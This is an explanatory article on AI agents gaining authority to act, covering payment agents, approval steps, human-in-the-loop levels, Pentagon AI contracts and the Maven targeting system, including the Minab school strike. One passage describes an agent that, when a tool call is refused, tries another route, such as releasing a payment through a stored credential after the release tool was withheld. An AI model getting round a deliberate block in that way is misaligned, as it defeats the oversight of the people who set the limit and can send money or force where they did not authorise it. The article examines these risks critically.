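# When AI Agents Move from Recommending to Acting in Defence, Finance and Civic Infrastructure

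## What is the difference between AI that recommends and AI that acts?

Decision-support systems, programs that gather data and propose options to a human decision-maker, date from the 1970s. Early ones used elaborate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses; newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, entered defence, finance and public administration in much the same role. Because they take in and produce text, their obvious uses were summarising intelligence reports, ranking suspicious transactions and drafting replies to benefit applicants. Such systems are advisory, meaning that their output changes nothing until a person or another system acts on it.

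The same models can now take operational actions, which are steps that change the world outside the model, such as approving a claim, transferring money or sending a drone to look at a road. A system can do this without a different model, but it needs authority to act, meaning the permissions, credentials and formal delegation that allow it to take those steps.

### From model to agent

A language model cannot open a file or move money on its own. Ordinary software around the model does those things through tools, which are functions in an application. A developer describes each tool to the model in words, giving its name, when to use it, and the details it needs, such as an amount or an account number.

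OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the process in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. The application runs the matching code, then sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before. The model either answers in plain words or returns another tool call, which repeats the process. The model never runs anything itself, and Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* gives the same account.

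OpenAI's examples of tools include looking up the weather, reading a customer's account details and issuing a refund for a lost order. The model requests all three in the same way, by writing text that contains a function name, and only the application's code turns the refund request into a payment.

That code usually also needs a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that proves to a bank, database or control room which account is making a request. The bank's computer then checks what that account may do, and the check is the same whether a clerk or a language model wrote the request.

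An agent's memory is a record of the work so far, which the application feeds to the model again at every round. According to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's manual for its agent-building toolkit, the record holds the instructions, the tool descriptions, and every earlier tool call and result. When the record nears the maximum length the model can take in, the software replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. An early instruction such as "never pay a new supplier without asking me" could be lost this way. Lasting rules belong in a separate file that the software resends with every request.

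An AI agent here means a language model that works towards a goal in a loop of planning, calling software tools and reading the results. Anthropic's example is a request to repair some failing software tests. The model calls a tool that runs the tests, and the result shows three failures. It reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then reports the repair, and the loop ends because that reply contains no tool call. The model chose each call in light of earlier results instead of following a fixed sequence. A bigger job can take dozens of calls. By default the toolkit doesn't limit the number of rounds or spending, though a developer can cap both.

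### One payment queue, three settings

In a hypothetical example, a company connects a language model to its payment system and tells it to keep supplier payments on time and watch for errors. An invoice for £18,400 arrives from a known supplier, but the bank account on it does not match the one on file.

In the first setting, the agent's only tool reads the payment queue, and its credential is read-only. It fetches the invoice, compares it with earlier ones and comments that the account number has changed and someone should ring the supplier before paying. If the comment is wrong or missing, a clerk may still catch the problem.

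For the second setting, the company adds a tool that creates draft payments. The agent fills in the payee, amount, account and date, and the draft waits until a clerk presses "release". This is an approval step, where the system must stop until a person consents. Developers can buy or download ready-made approval steps. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* documents one that pauses before a tool call and checks whether the developer has already allowed or trusted it. If not, the software asks a person, and a refusal cancels the call.

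In the third setting, the company adds a tool that releases payments and extends the agent's credential to allow it. The agent calls the tool, the bank accepts the request and £18,400 leaves the account. The model, the instruction and the loop are the same as in the first setting; only the list of tools and a permission in the payment system have changed. But a misjudgement about that account number, which would have led to a poor comment in the first setting, would now send the money to a stranger.

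Anthropic's toolkit lets developers switch between modes close to these settings. In one mode, the model explores and proposes changes without editing the source files. In the default mode, the model needs approval to call any tool that the developer has not approved in advance. In another, the model can do nearly everything without approval, and Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments. In a fourth, a second model grants or refuses approval, so an approval prompt does not guarantee that a person is answering it.

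Where the company puts the limit matters because the tool list determines what the model can request, while the credential determines what the payment system will accept. If the developer leaves out the release tool, but the agent can run commands on a computer that stores a credential with release rights, the agent still has a way to release the payment. Anthropic notes that when the software refuses a tool call, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying another approach is helpful when a file has moved, but much less helpful when someone blocked the action on purpose.

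*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates each AI system twice, once for what it can technically do and once for what the company allows it to do. One agent finds gaps in drilling sensor data and could repair them on its own from start to finish. The company requires a supervisor to approve consequential repairs because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The same agent could be limited to giving advice without changing its capability rating. A second system helps engineers who face some 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company allows it only to advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

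*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. But Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper limit on what a company may permit. The three payment settings differ technically only in their permissions, but a careful company would want far more evidence about the model's error rate before choosing the third.

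### Stages and levels of automation

Automation researchers had terms for this difference long before language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote control of undersea vehicles, drew up a ten-point scale from full human control to full computer control. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

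A single number for a whole system is too coarse for the payment agent, which reads the queue unaided in every setting. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. The three settings then look like this:

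| Setting | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the queue and comments | High | High | Low: the agent suggests, the clerk decides | None |
| Prepares a payment | High | High | Fairly high: the agent proposes one complete payment | Only after approval (level 5) |
| Releases the payment | High | High | High | High: the agent pays, then reports (level 7) |

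The first two columns never change. Even in the advisory setting, the clerk sees the queue as the agent has sorted and described it, which gives the agent a good deal of influence even though it cannot act. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a commentary from the US National Defense University, argues that military software that ranks, frames and narrows information before anyone looks at it has already partly determined the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the effect.

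The boundary also blurs at the first stage, because gathering information can itself require action. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes agents that could redirect a sensor on their own initiative when the data on a possible target look thin. Such an agent only advises on the strike, yet it is already moving equipment around. Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, covers several stages in one product: it can recommend sending a drone, and it can also turn decisions into orders for the drones and weapons connected to it. (Davidovic finds no public evidence that a language model runs it.)

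Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the idea that human control and automation are opposite ends of a single scale, which implies that every gain in automation reduces control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) offers the surgical robot as a counterexample, since its automation gives the surgeon finer control of the incision. The objection also applies, to some extent, to payments. An agent that releases money by itself may leave the company in better control than a clerk who approves three hundred drafted payments in a morning, provided the agent can pay only known payees, only up to a fixed sum, and has a working stop button.

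### In, on and out of the loop

People in all three sectors use a shorthand for the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must start or approve each action, as in the second payment setting. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. The third setting would work this way if each payment were held for ten minutes so that a supervisor could cancel it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop that particular action. People may still have set limits beforehand on the amount, rate, place, time or type of action, and they may read the logs afterwards.

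These terms fit single actions better than whole systems. A company might let its agent pay invoices under £500 but require a clerk to approve larger ones, so the same agent has a human in the loop only for the larger invoices. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their definition allows for such mixtures because an approver takes part only when the stakes are high.

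Being on the loop is the least secure of the three positions because it depends on the supervisor having time to notice and object. Annett and Giordano describe a drift from decision-maker to supervisor in which the person keeps formal authority but the pace of operations leaves less time to use it.

### Reversibility and machine speed

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state at a tolerable cost. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits a change to a source-control repository, which keeps the old version, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. Each sector has its own version of the contrast:

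- In defence, a commander can recall a drone sent to observe a road, but not a missile that has hit a truck.
- In finance, trading algorithms have caused flash crashes that cost billions of dollars within minutes, and yet, as Shneiderman points out, market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage.
- In civic infrastructure, a utility can reconnect a household it cut off by mistake, but it cannot take back badly treated water that people have drunk.

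A reversible action can also become irreversible with time. The company can perhaps recover its £18,400 if someone notices on Tuesday afternoon, but by Friday the stranger may have emptied the account.

A system works at machine speed when its actions take effect before a person could examine each one. Some machines have to work this fast. Shneiderman groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers, which leave no time for a human to intervene. Trading algorithms react to prices before a trader could read them, and a protective relay on a power line cuts off a fault within a fraction of a second. Requiring approval for each action would defeat the purpose of these systems. Shneiderman accepts leaving people out only if the system is designed extremely carefully, tested extensively and continually monitored in use.

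That condition is easier to meet for an airbag, which has one action and a narrow trigger, than for an agent that chooses its own steps. A language model is also slow by these standards, often taking seconds over each reply, but an agent can still produce work faster than people can check it. An agent that prepares a payment every ten seconds produces 360 an hour, while a clerk who needs two minutes to check each one gets through 30. Having a person check every payment would take twelve clerks, and a company with only two would either build up a long queue or approve payments without thinking about them.

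### What the word "agent" leaves open

The word "agent" does not capture these differences. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition, even among the leading developers. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Neither definition specifies whether the system may spend money. A system under any of the three payment settings could be called an agent, and so could Davidovic's sensor-tasking system.

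Numbered levels help only if the reader knows which scheme they come from. At ExxonMobil, an A2 agent gives advice and people do everything else, while an A3 agent works under supervision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which describes another scheme for governing agents, uses A2 for an agent that may take a consequential action once a person has approved it, and A3 for one that acts by itself within set bounds. A bank that bought an "A3 agent" would still have to check which tools it has and what its credential allows it to do.

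## Who decides that a system may act, and where is that decision made?

The payment agent described above was no more capable when it paid invoices than when it commented on them. Someone at the company had given it a tool and permission to use it. If that is typical, moving a system from recommending to acting is a policy decision, which a better model only makes more attractive.

In a thought experiment, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and computer the same and vary only the user's role. The request is always to explain the economic effect of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and waits, while for a user acting as a consultant it drafts a plan, does the reading itself and comes back for comments. They also separate autonomy from what an agent can reach through its tools. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised,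 while one with many tools may stop to ask at every step. An organisation therefore has to decide both what the agent can access and how often it must ask.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* calls whoever declares the upper limit on what an agent may do the "principal". In its example, a language model acting as a research analyst can write a valid order to a broker, but neither that ability nor its role entitles it to place the order.

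Capability still matters, because a model that misreads invoices should not have payment rights. The ExxonMobil process that Zheng and colleagues describe therefore starts from the capability rating. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at a given level of permission is acceptable. If the risk is too high even with people fully in control, the system goes back for redesign.

### Where someone grants authority

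An organisation may never write a document headed "authority to act". The decision is usually scattered over settings and paperwork that different people control:

- An administrator grants write access, so that a credential which could only read records can now change them.
- A manager sets an approval threshold, the amount or risk score above which a person must consent.
- A developer chooses what happens when no one answers in time. If an unanswered request lapses, a person is in the loop. If it goes through, the person is only on the loop, whatever the company calls the arrangement.
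- A supervisor approves in batches. One click can record 300 consents from someone who looked at five of the items.
- An official authorises a whole class of actions in advance, such as all payments to one supplier until March, or all fire against drones that enter a certain area. The system then applies the rule to cases the official has never seen.
- A buyer and a supplier agree a contract term on what the buyer may use the model for.

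The threshold is the easiest of these to quantify. In an invented example, an agent handles 10,000 invoices a month, of which 80% are under $1,000, 15% are between $1,000 and $10,000, and 5% are larger. In each group, 0.5% of the payments it proposes are wrong, and a clerk who reviews a wrong payment always catches the error.

| Rule | Invoices people approve | Invoices the agent pays unseen | Expected wrong payments that no one sees |
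|---|---|---|---|
| People approve everything | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| People approve from $1,000 upwards | 2,000 | 8,000 | 40 |
| People approve only above $10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 47.5 |

Raising the threshold from $1,000 to $10,000 saves the clerks 1,500 reviews and lets through only 7.5 more errors. But those extra errors could cost anywhere from $7,500 to $75,000, whereas the 40 errors let through at the old threshold cost less than $40,000 in total, because each is under $1,000. The change takes one line of configuration and leaves the model the same, and a finance director who never reads configuration files may not hear about it.

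The default for unanswered requests can remove some of the threshold's protection. Suppose the software releases a payment after 24 hours without a reply, and the clerks fail to reply about a tenth of the 500 largest invoices. The agent then pays 50 of them without review, and the company should expect about one wrong payment of more than $10,000 every four months. An average error rate also somewhat understates the risk. One misread invoice layout could produce the same mistake hundreds of times, and a fraudster who learns the threshold can send bills for $9,900 to avoid review.

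### Authority by contract

A contract term can settle the same question for a whole institution, as a dispute between the US military and its AI suppliers showed in 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memo. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the memo required that, within 180 days, contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use".

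Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It rejected the lawful-use wording because existing laws might leave loopholes, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and quickly reached follow-up agreements with the other three companies.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the agreement's main clause. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but the system may not direct autonomous weapons by itself where a law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. Similar wording covers other high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker. In these cases, the clause requires human control only where other rules do, and those rules include the department's own policy.

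OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not widen what the military may do. It also keeps the model on cloud servers, where it runs its own safeguards, and involves staff with security clearances. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, thinks the safeguards may be the most meaningful protection because they can block a use as it happens. A contractor's legal remedies arrive months or years later, and the government interprets the terms in the meantime. But the January memo also calls for models without usage restrictions that limit lawful military applications, and it is unclear which provision would prevail if a safeguard blocked a lawful use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

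Outsiders cannot check much of this. The Intercept sued for the contract papers and received an OpenAI amendment in which the government had blacked out everything under the heading "System Oversight". The Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but this may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

How far a supplier can hold out is also unsettled. On 25 September 2026, an appeals court upheld the action against Anthropic two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the possibility that an over-constrained model could shut down mid-operation. A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views.

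### Has judgment moved before the final approval?

Thresholds and contract clauses govern the moment when a payment goes out or a weapon fires. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that in military targeting the human decision may already have little substance by then. She examines the kill chain, the sequence of finding, identifying, tracking, choosing, striking and assessing a target. She is concerned with agents that merge sensor feeds, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture, or that use that picture to manage a battle.

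Four features make such agents useful, and in her view each also takes authority away from people. By authority she means both the right and power to make morally and legally significant choices and the right and duty to form the beliefs behind those choices.

The first feature is initiative, meaning that an agent decides when it has enough evidence, whereas a conventional system stops for human input at points its designers fixed in advance. The agent might recall that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, and so accept lower confidence this time, or send another sensor, without consulting the operator.

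Agents can also interpret questions and evidence. A commander might say that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and ask which. The agent could notice that three cameras had recorded a bit of blue matching the hostage's clothing, and offer a probable answer. Older systems could hardly do this, because someone had to program their goals beforehand. But the operator may not be able to reconstruct how the agent weighed the evidence.

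A goal-directed agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector would break the order into surveillance, threat identification and interception, and rearrange those tasks when a new radar track appeared. It would then be working from its own interpretation of the commander's intent.

The last is dynamic memory. An agent that rated an area low-threat six hours ago may raise the rating because new radar data resemble a pattern that came before an ambush elsewhere. The agent can therefore treat two situations differently even though they look identical to an observer, who can't easily tell whether it had more information or made a mistake.

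Participants in international talks on autonomous weapons have converged on a demand for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", without agreeing on what these are for. Davidovic therefore proposes a low standard: human judgment must at least be part of the explanation for why one target was hit and another spared. Most of that explanation lies in how the data was sorted and merged, so if an agent did the sorting, human approval at the end does not meet the standard.

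One objection she considers is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that people need not decide every step, but thinks the agent's shifting sub-goals and memory leave the result too far removed from anyone's intention. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She takes this more seriously, but no person could follow that much processing, so the supervisor would need a second AI that also interprets. She leaves open whether it is enough for people to oversee agents that oversee other agents. In any case, those people would be judging whether the software performs as expected, not whether a truck is a lawful target.

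The remaining objection is that a human still makes the final decision to strike. She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but omits the suspect's alibi, which video supports. The prosecutor files charges. If we were later asked why an innocent person was charged, we would point to what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor made the decision to charge.

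The comparison works well for omitted evidence, but it may imply too much, since human intelligence staff have always filtered what commanders see, and few people conclude that commanders therefore never exercised judgment. The agent must differ in some other way, presumably in that a commander can question a human analyst and a court can hold one responsible. If so, her conclusion is strongest where nobody has time to go back to the source material, and weaker where the commander can check the drone footage. She also relies more on plausible designs than on systems in the field, and notes that it is unclear how far such uses have got in practice.

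*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) raises a similar worry for different reasons, arguing that automation bias, rationalisation and shorter decision cycles erode deliberation even when people formally stay in the loop. Training or slower procedures might ease those problems, but Davidovic's problem would remain even if the commander were perfectly attentive.

She sees two policy options. One is to ban language-model agents from these tasks, which she considers unrealistic because militaries and industry are already adopting them, though she leaves open whether an ideal world would ban them. The other is to rethink what human judgment is supposed to achieve, and for the present she recommends four steps:

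- Stop using human judgment as the central safeguard in places where it has no real effect, since there it is "window dressing" that distracts from other protections.
- Develop new ways to test the agents, including deliberate attacks, real-world trials and trials of people and machines working together.
- Require strong oversight mechanisms, including control software that no language model interprets.
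- Limit how far human judgment may sit from the outcome, according to whether its purpose is safety, responsibility, dignity or institutional stability.

The software in the third step, like the approval steps described earlier, is ordinary code that can stop a tool call regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. But it cannot ensure that the agent shows a commander the right evidence. The same problem can occur in the invoice office, where a clerk may approve a payment because the agent's summary left out a changed bank account. The table above therefore overstates how well review works, because it is based on the assumption that every review catches its error.

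### Does competition force the step?

Both arguments assume that someone could have chosen otherwise. A rival view holds that tempo and competition leave no such choice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how tools introduced as advisory create pressure to delegate, because commanders struggle to keep up with them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that fear of an adversary's delegation may speed up delegation more than any advance in capability. If so, it hardly matters who has the authority to approve delegation, since anyone in that position would approve it.

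American policy in 2026 gives this view some support. The January memo, as Tillipman quotes it, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. Anthropic lost a great deal by refusing, and the Pentagon still got models from its rivals.

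Yet these are decisions too. The secretary's office issued the memo on a specific date, and each waiver needs a vote or a signature. Competition made it costly for any one supplier to refuse and easy for the buyer to go elsewhere, so the choice effectively moved from the suppliers to the department. Fear of a rival is a belief about what the rival will do, and that belief can be wrong. The cyber paper itself expresses doubt that full delegation would end delay, because officials would still have to work out what people with conflicting and unstated preferences want.

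Usage data also suggest that autonomy is not simply driven by capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default needs a person to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas if new models had caused it, it should have jumped at each release. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still monitoring its work.

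These data come from one seller and mostly concern programmers, whose mistakes are often easy to undo. The study also has a finding that fits the tempo view. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. The volume of work was enough to reduce these users' involvement, even without an adversary hurrying them.

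Tempo limits the options, though much more in some settings than in others. A supplier's invoice due in thirty days leaves plenty of time for a clerk to approve it. An incoming missile leaves no time for an approval step, but someone can still decide days earlier what the defence system may shoot at, and where. In finance, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats delegated autonomy as a design parameter and forecasts, on theoretical grounds, "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents serving as supervised assistants and constrained execution tools.

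It is harder to say who authorised a system in an emergency, because officials grant authority in small steps. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes this process in a military organisation under strain. Officials approve standing rules because observations arrive too fast, make credentials last longer because renewing them is difficult, and allow automatic repairs because staff are overloaded. Each step is reasonable, but together they can give a system powers that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

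### What an accountable decision would contain

A grant of authority that someone can answer for needs at least a named person, a stated scope and an expiry date.

Naming the person responsible matters partly because, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes, users often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it is unclear who has authority to intervene. In the scheme of Zheng and colleagues, once people stop supervising individual steps, failures come mostly from badly designed goals and limits. The person named should therefore be the one who set those limits, not the clerk on shift.

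The scope should cover the permitted actions, amounts and recipients, the default when nobody replies, and how the agent may sort evidence before a person decides. An expiry date deals with the emergency problem because a temporary relaxation ends unless someone renews it, and whoever renews it can review all the current relaxations together. The clause OpenAI published has a scope, though a borrowed one, and names no responsible official or end date.

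The record for the hypothetical invoice agent could fit on an index card. It names the finance director, who allows the agent to pay invoices under $1,000 to suppliers already on file until 31 March. A clerk must approve larger payments after seeing both the original invoice and the agent's summary, and a request that gets no answer within two days lapses. From 1 April, the agent can't use its credential to release money until the director signs again.

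## How close has military targeting software come to acting?

American targeting software has reached roughly the same point as the payment agent that drafts a payment and waits for a clerk to release it. Maven Smart System, which US forces used in their 2026 war with Iran, finds possible targets, proposes ways to strike them, and lets a user order the strike from the same screen.

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis software company, then became the main industry partner. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published one of the fullest public accounts of the system, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025,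 and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

### A target's path through Maven

Maven starts by merging data from many sources onto one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Such sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents, many in formats that other systems cannot read. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

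Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, then search the satellite and drone feeds. When a model finds a potential target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Analysts remain responsible for checking each box, which the interface lets them confirm or reject quickly.

The user can then select a target and see which aircraft or other weapons are close enough to strike it. A recommendation algorithm ranks these options, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. After choosing one, the user orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors.

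Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said targeting used to take eight or nine systems, "where humans were literally moving detections left and right". Those handovers wasted time, but each one probably also meant another person saw the target.

The software may also do part of the work that follows a decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions of military decision-support systems in general. One is to automate steps that carry out a decision, such as writing a correctly formatted order and sending it to the unit concerned. After a strike, Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

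### What language models add

In Maven, each computer-vision model has a narrow task, such as finding vehicles in an image. The language models take in text, including the labels that the vision models produce, and help people make sense of it.

The two main uses CSIS identifies for language models are answering analysts' plain-language questions and finding patterns across thousands of detections over time. In a hypothetical case, computer vision might label a truck in each of forty images, and a language model might detect that the trucks visit the same warehouse every Thursday. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, says the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. An anonymous official at the agency credited computer vision with a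 tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase.

Palantir's tools for Maven include one that answers questions about documents a user uploads and another that gives AI assistants access to an organisation's own information. A third lets staff build language-model functions without writing code. Officers deciding what intelligence they may share with allies can also use a language model to search a library of disclosure policy.

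The model behind these tools was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts differ on how close it came to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) go further in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, writing that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

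These accounts may be closer than they look. A model that ranks thousands of known military sites by priority influences which ones the missiles hit first, even though it has not created any targets.

Language models remain part of the system despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*, a government legal brief revealed that the Pentagon was using xAI's model Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran.

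### Agent Network

Maven's assistants respond only when an analyst asks a question. Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, uses AI agents that look for developments without being asked. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The suppliers are Palantir and Lumbra, a company led by military and intelligence veterans.

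The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. As long as "select" means the final choice, this statement is compatible with agents doing much of the selecting beforehand. Suppose the agents scan 400 sites overnight and present three to a commander in the morning. The commander picks one, but the agents have already set aside the other 397, which is the initiative that Davidovic worried about.

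There is little evidence yet of how well the project works. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes a defence intelligence official outside the programme who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents. The official also thought tracking every agent's performance would be a major challenge and governing them all would be nearly impossible.

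Applied to the four stages of automation described earlier, the public accounts give roughly this picture:

| Function | Stage | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging data feeds | Acquiring information | Nearly everything | Looks at the combined map |
| Computer-vision detection | Analysing it | Finds and labels objects | Confirms or rejects labels |
| Language-model assistance | Analysing it, and part of selecting a decision | Answers questions, finds patterns, proposes courses of action | Asks, and judges the answers |
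| Ranking strike assets | Selecting a decision | Proposes and ranks options | Chooses one |
| Ordering the strike | Carrying it out | Can pass on the order after approval (level 5) | Gives the order |
| Assessing the strike | Acquiring and analysing information | Gathers imagery, reviews damage reports, lists new targets | Reviews the results |
| Agent Network | Acquiring and analysing information, and part of selecting a decision | Scans unprompted and presents options | Chooses and gives the order |

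Only the order itself clearly still depends on a person. By the time the user clicks, the software already has the target, the weapon and the route for the message, so removing the click would probably require little new code but much more trust in the software. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) wrote in March that language models were far from able to make targeting decisions. People familiar with Palantir's plans told him that the company expects the models' role to grow, and that this could eventually include autonomous targeting decisions. He found no sign that Palantir or the military wanted to remove people from the kill chain altogether.

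### How much faster is it?

Supporters most often cite a result from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 Maven was central to the corps' targeting. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied the system together.

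A hundredfold saving in staff is impressive even if the comparison is rough, but it compares an exercise with a war. If a cell overlooks a school in an exercise, nobody is killed, and a measure of speed and staffing may not include the mistake.

In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In Bloomberg Law's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Both statements could be true if they count different things, but a tenfold gain would suggest that the software helped far more than a twofold gain would.

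The first day was also unusually fast. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first-day figure. Albergotti describes a list of fixed Iranian targets that the military had compiled over decades, so Maven accounts for only part of the speed with which US forces worked through it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Klare reports more than 170 dead, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) reports 123, a figure other reports give for the children alone.

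The school building was once part of a compound belonging to the Revolutionary Guards, the Iranian force whose naval base is still less than 100 yards away. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that workers had added separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website.

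Press reports describe several chances to catch the mistake. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems did not connect. Later, the Pentagon's target-development software displayed warnings that the intelligence was old and needed rechecking. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

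The target should also have been checked again shortly before the strike. Albergotti's military sources said that lawyers scrutinise the standing target list and that reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd would normally ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Without that comparison, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

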